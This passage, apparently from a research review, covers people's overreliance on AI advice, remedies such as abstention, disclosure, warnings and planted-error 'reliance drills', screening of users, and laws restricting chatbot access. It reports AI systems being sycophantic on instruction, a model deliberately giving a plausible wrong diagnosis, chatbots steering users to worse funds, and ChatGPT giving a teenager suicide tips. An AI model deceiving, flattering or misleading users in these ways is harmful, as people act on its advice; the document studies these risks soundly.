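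An AI can also abstain, or withhold advice when it is unsure. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. If it withholds the 15 answers it is least sure of, and six of those are wrong, users receive only four wrong answers. If they follow 60% of wrong advice, the number they follow falls from six to 2.4, even though they are no better at spotting mistakes. They also miss the nine right answers that were withheld.

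This calculation assumes that people treat the remaining advice as they did before. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. Each decision had two good options, and when the AI gave advice, it recommended one of them. For one group, it gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. This group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

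Abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3% among people who rated their own financial expertise highly. Acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1% among the rest, though this drop could be due to chance.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of the advice. They reported less mental effort than self-rated experts who always got advice (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). Among those who always got advice, willingness to accept the AI's suggestion when their own first answer was poor fell from 57% to 41% over the session. With abstention, it was 61% before the AI first withheld an answer and 67% afterwards.

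Here the added acceptance was useful because all the advice was good. If the remaining advice includes mistakes, people might accept more of those too. In the calculation above, a rise in the follow rate from 60% to 75% would mean following 3 wrong answers instead of 2.4, which is still half as many as without abstention. Abstaining should therefore reduce harm even if it makes people somewhat more trusting, provided the AI can identify which of its answers are doubtful. People's actual skill did not predict how they responded to abstention, so those who become more receptive may not be the ones best able to spot a mistake.

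### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Instead of withholding an AI's advice, a company can publish how often it is right. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two of them were lying. The 545 participants guessed who was telling the truth in five episodes. They then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them.

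The researchers selected the guesses so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five episodes. About half the participants learned this accuracy rate before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, not told → told | Change in accuracy after advice, not told → told |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% → 14% | −5 points → about 0 |
| 40% | 24% → 17% | −2 points → +2 points |
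| 60% | 25% → 23% | about +10 points → about +10 points |

People who were not told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, however accurate it really was. Disclosing its accuracy therefore helped when the AI was worse than people expected, and it prevented a significant loss with the least accurate AI. The two-point changes with the AI of intermediate accuracy could be due to chance.

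Even with disclosure, people did not fully use the information. They still switched to the worst AI's guess in 14% of cases, although it did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Those who knew that the best AI was right 60% of the time could have matched its accuracy by always following it, but they reached only 46%. Disclosure corrected their opinion of the AI, but they were still about 60% confident in their own guesses, far more than their accuracy justified.

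The switch rates combine right and wrong advice, so they measure less directly how much harmful advice people avoided. The disclosed rate also applied exactly to the five guesses people saw. But a chatbot that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only half the time about a rare disease, so a user who knew only the overall figure might trust its advice on that disease too much.

### Showing advice only where it helps

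Designers could also vary when people see advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), a study led from MIT, presents a way to find the best policy without testing every possibility. The researchers tried it on fact-checking, using statements based on Wikipedia and, for each statement, GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that it was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. The researchers used the results to draw a curve showing how often people are right at each level of the estimate. They then compared it with how often the AI would be right if it decided alone. At three points on the curve, the comparison looks like this:

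| AI's estimate that the statement is true | People who see the estimate are right | AI alone is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People improve decisions when the AI is unsure but make them worse when it is confident. The curve implies that the AI should decide alone when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the other cases.

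The curve can also predict the results of untested policies. For example, if the AI's estimates are hidden, people know only that about 65% of the statements are true. They should then be right about 67% of the time, like people who see an estimate of 65%. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, not on how the system expresses or calculates it.

In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five policies, each on eight statements.

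| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

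All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. People put in somewhat less effort when they could see the AI's estimate, but hiding it to keep them alert would have lowered accuracy overall.

This supports letting the AI make some decisions, but it does not show that people overrely on it less. The policy raises accuracy mainly because people no longer override the AI when it is confident and right. When the AI is confident and wrong, no one corrects its mistake. That may be acceptable for sorting statements on a website, where average accuracy matters most, but not for decisions where one mistake can ruin someone's life.

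Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, people would still handle some statements under the best policy, but accuracy would be only negligibly higher than the AI's alone.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Warnings are easy to add, and lawmakers have proposed them for companion chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who each discussed a real conflict in their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to be sycophantic by treating whatever the user had done as justified.

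One group saw no label, and another saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The last group's banner added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

The plain label had no detectable effect. The other two slightly lowered how much people trusted the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. But no label reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. A small effect on how sure people were is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

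The researchers suggest that flattery affects feelings that a factual warning doesn't, or that people think the warning applies to others. A more basic weakness is that warnings can raise a user's estimate of how often the AI is wrong but don't show which answer is wrong or make it easier to check. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could err and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

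Repetition may weaken warnings further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people may learn to ignore a standard disclaimer under every answer, as they ignore banner advertisements. Showing a warning only beside doubtful answers could avoid this problem, but the AI would have to identify those answers.

### Teaching people about AI

Training could teach people things that a one-line warning can't. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest teaching users about specific weaknesses, such as explanations that contradict each other. They also suggest giving users plain summaries of what a model does well and badly, since a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means little to most people.

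The evidence that training reduces overreliance is weak. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce how often people followed ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. A much longer course did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial either.

Courses can also teach facts without changing behavior. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the role of one in training. They scored higher than a control group on a general AI-literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4) and gained most in knowledge about data. But they did not score reliably higher on the items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence, which are closer to what a user needs when an AI argues for a bad idea.

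### Reliance drills

Employers already send staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for AI advice, called a reliance drill, in which an organisation secretly plants mistakes in the advice its staff receive and checks whether they notice.

The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant. It should be subtle enough to test people, but serious enough that a competent person would do better alone. A language model can easily produce one. When told to mislead the user in one demonstration, GPT-4o Mini attributed a heart sound to the wrong disease and gave a plausible reason, although it usually answers the same question correctly.

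Next, the organisation assesses the risks and runs the drill, ready to stop it before anyone gets hurt. For example, a drill might give doctors an AI-drafted email to a patient that contains a dangerous error, and someone would have to intercept the email if a doctor tried to send it. Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills so that they don't coincide with medical emergencies, or letting some doctors suspend drills. Where the risk is always too high, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the organisation explains the drill to staff and checks for side effects. People who miss the mistake get a warning, then a course if they keep missing such mistakes.

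Drills could make checking worthwhile even when an AI is very accurate. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking catches 60% of errors, a mistake costs the user 100 euros, and checking an answer takes 2 euros' worth of time. The average benefit of checking an answer is then 0.60 euros, less than the time is worth. If drills add mistakes to another 3% of answers, and missing one is as unpleasant for the user as a real mistake, the benefit rises to 2.40 euros, more than the time is worth.

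Drills are still a proposal, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned after each conversation that their adviser had been wrong became much better at resisting it. Anthis and colleagues found that people were less willing to use an AI after seeing more of its errors. Both results suggest that seeing mistakes makes people warier, but neither shows whether an occasional drill makes them more careful months later.

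Staff who have been tricked several times might also become too wary and start rejecting good advice, or switch to an unmonitored chatbot, as Hunter and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a small rise in rejected advice could outweigh the benefit.

A failed drill is also weak evidence that an individual over-relies on AI. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, but a drill doesn't record how the person would have done alone. A medical student who misses a planted misdiagnosis might have made the same mistake without AI, in which case the student may need more medical training rather than more scepticism. Using repeated drills to decide who may use an AI would therefore also require measuring each person's unaided skill.

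The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Lower in some tasks, unchanged in others | Effect unclear | Moderate; results conflict |
| Explanations adapted to trust | 56% → 42% when trust is high | 35% → 56% when trust is low | Promising; small groups |
| Abstaining when unsure | Should fall, because users receive less of it | Higher among self-rated experts, perhaps lower among others | Weak; the experiment included no wrong advice |
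| Disclosing accuracy | Probably lower when the AI is worse than people expect | Little change when it is as good as they expect | Moderate; one experiment |
| Letting the AI decide when confident | All of it in those cases | All of it in those cases | Good for accuracy in fact-checking |
| Warnings | No reliable change | Not measured | Fairly good for flattering advice |
| AI-literacy training | No reduction after a short lesson | Unclear | Weak |
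| Reliance drills | Might fall | Might also fall | Indirect |

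## Whether over-reliant users can be identified by screening

Most of the remedies above slow everyone down, including people who were already careful. Screening could limit the extra protection to over-reliant users, if it can identify them. Its accuracy depends on its sensitivity, the share of over-reliant users it flags, and its specificity, the share of other users it lets through.

### Kinds of screen

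A company can screen users by age, by emotional or clinical vulnerability, by competence, or by how they behave while using the AI.

Age is the easiest of these to define, and age-check laws depend on it, but it is only loosely related to overreliance. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, younger adults were more likely to follow a chatbot's personal advice, but most of that advice was sound. Experiments with wrong advice have mostly tested adults, so they don't show whether a 15-year-old follows more of it than a 40-year-old.

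To screen for vulnerability, a company could ask users about depression and anxiety, or have an AI model look for signs of crisis in their conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations with Claude more often showed signs of actual harm when the user seemed vulnerable. Vulnerable people may follow more bad advice, or they may follow as much as other people and suffer more when it goes wrong. The second possibility would still be a good reason to protect them, but it would mean that a screen for vulnerability misses many people who are over-reliant and otherwise well.

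A competence test could cover the subject of the advice or how AI fails. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, which supports testing subject knowledge. But someone who passes a test on programming may know nothing about pensions, so a general chatbot would need a separate test for every subject.

Screening by behavior means recording what users do with advice, such as whether they open the sources or notice a planted error. It comes closest to measuring overreliance, but it is difficult in ordinary conversations, where nobody has marked which answers are wrong.

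Screening for over-reliance is a different task from vetting users for malicious intent. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe asking Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy. It refused, but it listed such tactics for a user who claimed to be the target and wanted to prepare. A malicious user could falsely make the same claim. The researchers also model a defender and an attacker with opposed interests who can both read the AI's advice. They prove that if the attacker can infer at least as much from the advice as the defender can, then advice that always gives the defender the best strategy also gives the attacker one. The AI can avoid this conflict only if it can identify who is asking.

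With overreliance, the person at risk is the user, so a safeguard can often protect careless users without hurting careful ones. For example, showing everyone the relevant lines of a medicine leaflet beside an answer helps careless users without having to identify them. Vetting users only for malice does nothing to protect over-reliant users with good intentions from bad advice, because they would pass the check.

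### Whether overreliance persists

Screening makes sense only if people who over-rely on AI keep doing so. Swaroop and colleagues tested this over a short period with their alien puzzles, splitting participants into two equal groups, one more over-reliant and one less. In their second experiment, participants' group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the timer (p < 0.0001).

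The test statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same half, assuming both splits were even, compared with 50% by chance. Overreliance therefore persisted to some extent, but a label based on the first ten minutes would have been wrong for about one person in three, even on the same task in the same session.

Some of this persistence may be unrelated to people's attitude to AI. Someone who is bad at the puzzles will keep making mistakes, some of which will match the AI's. Each participant also kept the same format throughout, such as seeing the advice first, and the formats produced different amounts of overreliance. Because the researchers split the group in the middle, half of the participants would have counted as over-reliant even if everyone had been careful.

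The first experiment also suggests that watching people while they are relaxed may reveal little about what they do in a hurry. It alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Behavior in the opening block predicted behavior in the other three if the opening block had a timer, but not if it didn't (p = 0.64). The second result comes from only 41 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest link.

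### What questionnaires and tests predict

A questionnaire would be easier than watching people work. Before the puzzles began, Swaroop and colleagues asked people about five broad personality traits, need for cognition and performance under pressure. None of these reliably predicted overreliance, though there were weak signs that people with a higher need for cognition over-relied less, as did more anxious people (those who scored higher on neuroticism). The study used only a few questions for each trait, which makes real links harder to detect.

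Shaw and Nave found much stronger relationships. In their first study, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had 3.47 times the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answers. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people. If a person would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers, the higher trust would raise that to about 93%. People whose fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was one standard deviation higher had 0.23 times the odds, which would lower the 80% to about 48%.

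In their second study, trust again predicted following the AI, but intelligence did not (p = 0.48). This may not conflict with the earlier result, because the second analysis seems to have counted right and wrong advice together. A person who follows more of the right advice and less of the wrong can look average on such a measure. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies and looked only at the AI's wrong answers, people with higher intelligence were again more likely to reject the answer and get the question right. So were people with a high need for cognition, although the first study alone had shown no reliable link between that trait and following wrong answers.

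The intelligence test took two minutes, so it would be practical as a screen. But these studies used reasoning puzzles, which are more like the items on an intelligence test than questions about a rash or a divorce are. People with low scores may also gain the most from an AI's correct answers, so excluding them could do them more harm than good.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants filled in a questionnaire designed to measure how easily people are persuaded. Within single experiments, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to behavior. Across three experiments combined, the trait that mattered most was need for cognition. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Feedback showing that the adviser had always been wrong made a far larger difference.

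In those experiments, participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no better at resisting the AI. A competence test based on self-ratings would still have passed them.

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, compared measures from before and after students used an AI. Fifty students with Python programming experience solved 14 problems with a chatbot. On six of the problems, the chatbot's first suggestion contained a planted error. Beforehand, the students rated their programming knowledge and confidence, their understanding of AI, their trust in it, their worries about it and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking).

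| Measure | Correlation with following wrong suggestions | Correlation with rejecting right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Programming knowledge, before | not significant | −0.44 |
| Programming confidence, before | not significant | −0.31 |
| Need for cognition, before | not significant | −0.31 |
| General trust in AI, before | not significant | not significant |
| Trust in the chatbot, after | 0.44 | not significant |
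| Own estimate of overreliance, after | 0.36 | not significant |

None of the earlier measures predicted overreliance. Three predicted underreliance, with students rejecting more of the good suggestions if they knew less about programming, were less confident or enjoyed thinking less. A screen that selected these students for extra warnings could have led them to reject even more good suggestions. With only 50 students, however, correlations weaker than about 0.28 would not have been statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out modest links between the measures and overreliance.

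The timing of the measurement may explain why trust looks important in some studies and irrelevant in others. Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the puzzles, when people who had been following the assistant may have reported more trust because of that experience. Screening has to happen before people get access, and trust measured beforehand did not predict how Pitts and colleagues' students behaved.

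### Trust that changes from one question to the next

Srinivasan and Thomason cite two earlier studies in which a general tendency to trust did not predict how much people relied on AI. In their own experiments, the trust people reported after one question did predict what they did on the next. The correlation between trust and following wrong advice was between 0.50 and 0.78, depending on the task. They calculated it from the average behavior at each trust level, which smooths out much of the variation between individuals, so the correlation between a single rating and a single decision is weaker.

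If trust rises and falls with experience, a permanent label of "over-reliant" would often be out of date. A system could instead watch for moments of high trust, but Srinivasan and Thomason tried to detect such moments without asking users, with poor results. Their best method did about as well as one that catches half of those moments and is wrong half the times it flags one.

People can also follow advice that they have good reason to distrust. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in their decision. The experiment varied the reason for distrust,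 not how distrustful people were by nature, but it suggests that screening shouldn't treat wary users as safe. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that was always wrong still persuaded most participants, even though they had come to distrust it.

### A screen applied to 10,000 users

Even a fairly accurate screen makes many mistakes when most users don't have the problem it looks for. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 users are over-reliant, and that a screen has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. It would correctly flag 1,400 over-reliant users, miss the other 600, and wrongly flag 1,600 users who aren't over-reliant.

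| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Not over-reliant | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,000 people flagged, 1,400 (47%) are over-reliant and 1,600 are not, so a flag is not proof of over-reliance. The screen also misses 600 over-reliant people. A flag still provides some information, since over-reliance is more than five times as common among flagged users as among the rest (47% against 9%).

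In general, the share of flagged users who are over-reliant is

s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of all users who are over-reliant, s is the sensitivity and q is the specificity. If only 5% of users were over-reliant, the same screen would be right about just 16% of the people it flagged. With 20% over-reliant, it would need a specificity of nearly 96% before four in five flags were correct.

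All of these inputs are assumptions. Over-reliance is a matter of degree, so the 20% figure depends on the cutoff chosen. The assumed accuracy is slightly better than Swaroop and colleagues' results imply for predicting the next ten minutes of the same task.

None of these studies validates a screen for everyday use. To validate one, researchers would have to set the cutoff in advance, screen a new group of people, and check weeks later whether the people flagged followed more harmful advice on different subjects. They would also need to know what each person would have decided alone.

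### Testing users with planted errors

A behavioral screen could plant errors in the advice a user receives, as reliance drills do. One planted error is not enough, because careful people sometimes miss an error and careless people sometimes notice one. Suppose, as before, that 2,000 of 10,000 users are over-reliant, and that they follow 80% of planted errors while other users follow 40%.

| Planted errors | User is flagged after following | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged users who are over-reliant |
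|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 51% | 94% | 67% |
| 5 | at least 4 | 74% | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | at least 7 | 88% | 95% | 80% |

Under these assumptions, a test with ten planted errors would identify over-reliant users reasonably well. But the calculation assumes that a person's chance of following an error doesn't change with the subject, the deadline or their mood, and the experiments above give good reason to doubt that. The company would also have to mislead every user ten times and correct each error before anyone acted on it. A training course for hospital staff could conceivably do this, but it would be hard to justify for people who ask a public chatbot about their health.

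### Objections to screening

Screening requires information that many users would rather keep private. Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million conversations without knowing who had written them, because they wanted only overall rates. A company that screens users has to link its findings to individual accounts. If it screens for vulnerability, it has to record which users seem depressed or in crisis. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that others could use estimates of people's trust to manipulate them. For example, a list of easily persuaded customers would be valuable to anyone selling a bad investment fund.

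Screens can also burden some groups more than others. In a study described in the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to AI forecasts. Responding to a forecast isn't a mistake unless the forecast is bad, so the study doesn't show that these groups over-rely on AI. But a screen that measured only how far people move toward AI advice would flag more of them. It might also flag more religious people, who were more likely to follow the mostly sound advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. A company could check for such bias by comparing how often its screen wrongly flags careful users in each group, but it would then need to know each user's sex, politics or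 religion.

Users can cheat on screening tests. If access depends on a questionnaire, people can claim to love difficult thinking, and they can answer a competence test with the help of another chatbot. Faking is harder when the screening records ordinary behavior, but a user who suspects a test could reject all of the AI's advice for a while or open a new account. The incentive to cheat depends on what happens to people who fail.

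### Extra protection instead of exclusion

Most of these objections are weaker if flagged users keep their access and get extra protection. The 1,600 people flagged by mistake in the example would then face some delay, and they would have little reason to cheat. Suppose the AI gives each user 95 right answers and five wrong ones, and over-reliant users follow 80% of the wrong ones while others follow 40%. Excluding all 3,000 flagged users would prevent them from following wrong advice 8,800 times, but it would also deprive them of 285,000 right answers.

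Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest that having over-reliant people answer before they see the AI's advice could protect them. Among over-reliant people working against the timer, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. The less over-reliant half did about equally well either way and worked faster when they saw the advice at once, so making everyone answer first would have slowed them down for no clear gain. The researchers found this by exploring their data afterwards, and the comparison probably rests on only about two dozen over-reliant people. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments also support targeting protection, since reasons for doubt helped most when they appeared only at moments of high trust.

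Screening may be unnecessary, however, if the protective measure places little burden on users. In the example, over-reliant users follow 8,000 wrong answers in total and the others follow 16,000, because there are four times as many of them. A measure that made people follow wrong advice a quarter less often would prevent 2,200 cases if only flagged users got it and 6,000 if everyone did. Leaving out the 7,000 unflagged users is worthwhile only if the measure would annoy them, slow them down or make them reject good advice. The case for screening would be stronger if over-reliant users also received much more bad advice than other people, as some users in long, troubled conversations might.

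## Restricting access: the rules, the case for them and the case against

A law can restrict access without identifying which users are over-reliant. It can exclude everyone under 18, forbid AI systems from giving certain kinds of advice, or let only trained people supervise a system. Such rules are easier to apply than a screen for overreliance, but they also affect many people who would have used the advice sensibly.

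### Limits by age

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but it probably covers general assistants like ChatGPT.

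That first law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexual content.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The legislature passed it by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*).

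GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the full text. From July 1, 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must limit children's use to one hour per session and two hours per day. They must also switch off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from diagnosing or treating children, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. A company can identify children by using an age signal from the device's operating system or app store. Otherwise it must give all users the children's protections.

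Lecher writes that the company must alert the parents if a child seems about to attempt suicide, but the text allows the company to connect the child directly to a crisis line instead.

The new law also deletes the earlier law's duties towards known minors. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, but the new protections don't start until July 2027. Neither set of protections therefore appears to apply for the first six months of 2027, although the duty to have a suicide procedure continues.

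By December 2026, Congress had considered both stricter and looser rules but enacted neither. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April. K-12 Dive reports that all AI chatbot users would have to verify their age, whereas The Record describes the check as a condition for using an AI companion. The bill's official description, in *S. 3062* (U.S. Congress, 2025), refers to "artificial intelligence chatbots" and does not limit the checks to companions.

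The House of Representatives passed a milder bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026), but key senators gave it little chance in that form. The bill would require chatbot companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, offer crisis resources when they mention suicide, and adopt policies on dangers such as gambling and drugs (Congressional Research Service, *The House Passes the KIDS Act*). A Senate committee has since advanced four competing proposals, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A federal law may also override California's rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do this to state AI laws.

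Some companies have set their own limits for minors. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025. In early 2026, OpenAI began using account behavior to predict which ChatGPT users are minors and gave those accounts stricter settings. The British government is bringing chatbots under the Online Safety Act, its main law on harmful online content (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026).

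### Limits by kind of advice and by qualification

Other rules apply to users of any age. A 2025 Illinois law bans companies from offering therapy by AI. Licensed therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited using its services to provide tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. That rule governs how customers use the service, and ChatGPT has continued to answer health questions from the public.

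The European Union's AI Act regulates who may supervise an AI in "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU moved to postpone them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

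The European rules come closest to addressing the kind of overreliance the experiments measure. But they depend on awareness and training, which have not protected people well, including the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

The American rules mostly address dangers other than harmful advice, such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional dependence. A time limit reduces a child's exposure to a chatbot, but a child can still get a wrong answer about medicine in the first minute of a one-hour session and follow it.

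### The argument for restriction

The argument for restricting a group's access depends on four claims: AI advice predictably harms some members of the group, milder remedies leave much of that harm in place, companies or governments can identify the group, and losing access would do its members more good than harm.

The claim about predictable harm is most convincing for vulnerable people, judging by the records of conversations with Claude. The deaths that led to the new laws show how serious the harm might be, but not how often AI causes it. There is little evidence that minors follow more ordinary wrong advice than adults do.

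Supporters of restriction can reply that lawmakers shouldn't wait for better statistics when children's lives may be at stake. This is a good reason to require crisis procedures, which have little effect on other users, but a weaker reason for restrictions that also take away help with homework.

An adult who understands that a chatbot may be wrong might still prefer to use it, and a rule that overrides this choice for the person's own good needs a stronger justification than one that protects others. A doctor who follows a chatbot's wrong advice, for example, can harm a patient who never chose to take the risk. Rules about who may use AI in hospitals or courts are therefore easier to defend than rules about who may ask it for personal advice.

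The evidence partly supports the claim that milder remedies are not enough, since warnings had little effect and links to sources had only a modest one. But researchers have mostly tested one change at a time, and combining changes might work better. Companies can also reduce harm without changing how users behave, by building systems that make fewer mistakes or don't exploit people's trust.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI companies become fiduciaries when they design assistants that seem to act for the user and invite long-term reliance. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in the interest of another person who depends on their judgment. As fiduciaries, the companies would owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, even if no user had yet come to harm. If training a chatbot to keep people talking conflicted with users' interests,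 the company would have to remove or neutralise the conflict, or stop. It would also have to monitor for harm across its users.

These duties would protect vulnerable people without anyone having to identify them. They would do less about honest mistakes, because a loyal adviser can still be wrong. Lange's framework doesn't necessarily cover models that people download and run themselves.

Over-reliant users are difficult to identify, and age is only a rough proxy for over-reliance. Age checks also burden people the rule isn't meant to restrict. The GUARD Act would require users to prove their age repeatedly, for example with an identity document or biometric data, according to The Record. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the bill as introduced could force age checks on nearly every public chatbot.

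California's device signal is less intrusive, but it normally depends on the age entered when someone sets up the device. A child who borrows a parent's tablet may therefore count as an adult. Even a fairly accurate check would wrongly restrict many adults, because they outnumber children. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are under 18 and the check misclassifies 5% of each group. It would let 50 children through and wrongly restrict 450 adults.

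### When losing access does more good than harm

The remaining claim is that exclusion costs people less than it saves them. Shaw and Nave's first study allows a rough calculation. Access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points on questions where it was set to be right, and lowered accuracy by 14.3 points where it was set to be wrong. Access therefore improves accuracy on average when

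q × 25.2 > (1 − q) × 14.3

where q is the share of questions that the AI gets right. This is true if q is above 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%.

The calculation so far treats all decisions as equally important. If a wrong decision caused by bad advice costs k times as much as a right decision gained from good advice is worth, q has to be above

14.3k ÷ (25.2 + 14.3k)

For access to help, the AI has to be right more than 85% of the time when k is 10 and more than 98% of the time when k is 100.

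The same formula shows how harmful mistakes must be before people are better off without an AI of a given accuracy. The last column is for a hypothetical over-reliant user who loses twice as many points to wrong advice but gains as much from right advice.

| AI is right | Average user is better off without it if k is above | Over-reliant user is better off without it if k is above |
|---|---|---|
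| 80% | 7 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 33 | 17 |
| 99% | 174 | 87 |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, excluding only over-reliant users would make sense if k is between 17 and 33 and a perfect screen could find them. A realistic screen narrows that range. In the earlier example, the screen flags 3,000 of 10,000 users, and 1,400 of those flagged are over-reliant. If users who are not over-reliant lose 14.3 points to wrong advice, the flagged group as a whole is better off without access only if k is above about 23. Above about 31, the unflagged group is better off without access too.

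If a mistake does less than 23 times as much harm as a right answer does good, nobody should lose access because of this screen. If it does more than 31 times as much, everyone would do better without the AI's advice. Excluding only flagged users makes sense between those two values. The range widens to about 17 to 29 if over-reliant users lose three times as many points as others.

The harm a wrong answer can do varies far more between questions than the tendency to follow bad advice seems to vary between users. A wrong dose can kill, while a wrong answer about a film does almost no harm. This is an argument for restricting certain kinds of advice rather than certain people's access.

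The numbers depend on several assumptions:

- People behave the same at other error rates. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time, and users who found an assistant more reliable would probably follow more of both its right and its wrong answers.
- The AI's overall accuracy also holds for the kind of question at hand.
- The gains and losses measured on trick questions apply to real decisions. On questions without a tempting wrong answer, unaided people might do better, and bad advice could then do more damage.
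- People who lose access decide alone. Someone who would see a doctor instead loses less from a restriction, and someone who would turn to a worse chatbot could end up following more bad advice.

The calculation also measures only the quality of decisions, leaving out the value of saving time and of being free to choose one's own adviser.

### What restrictions do in practice

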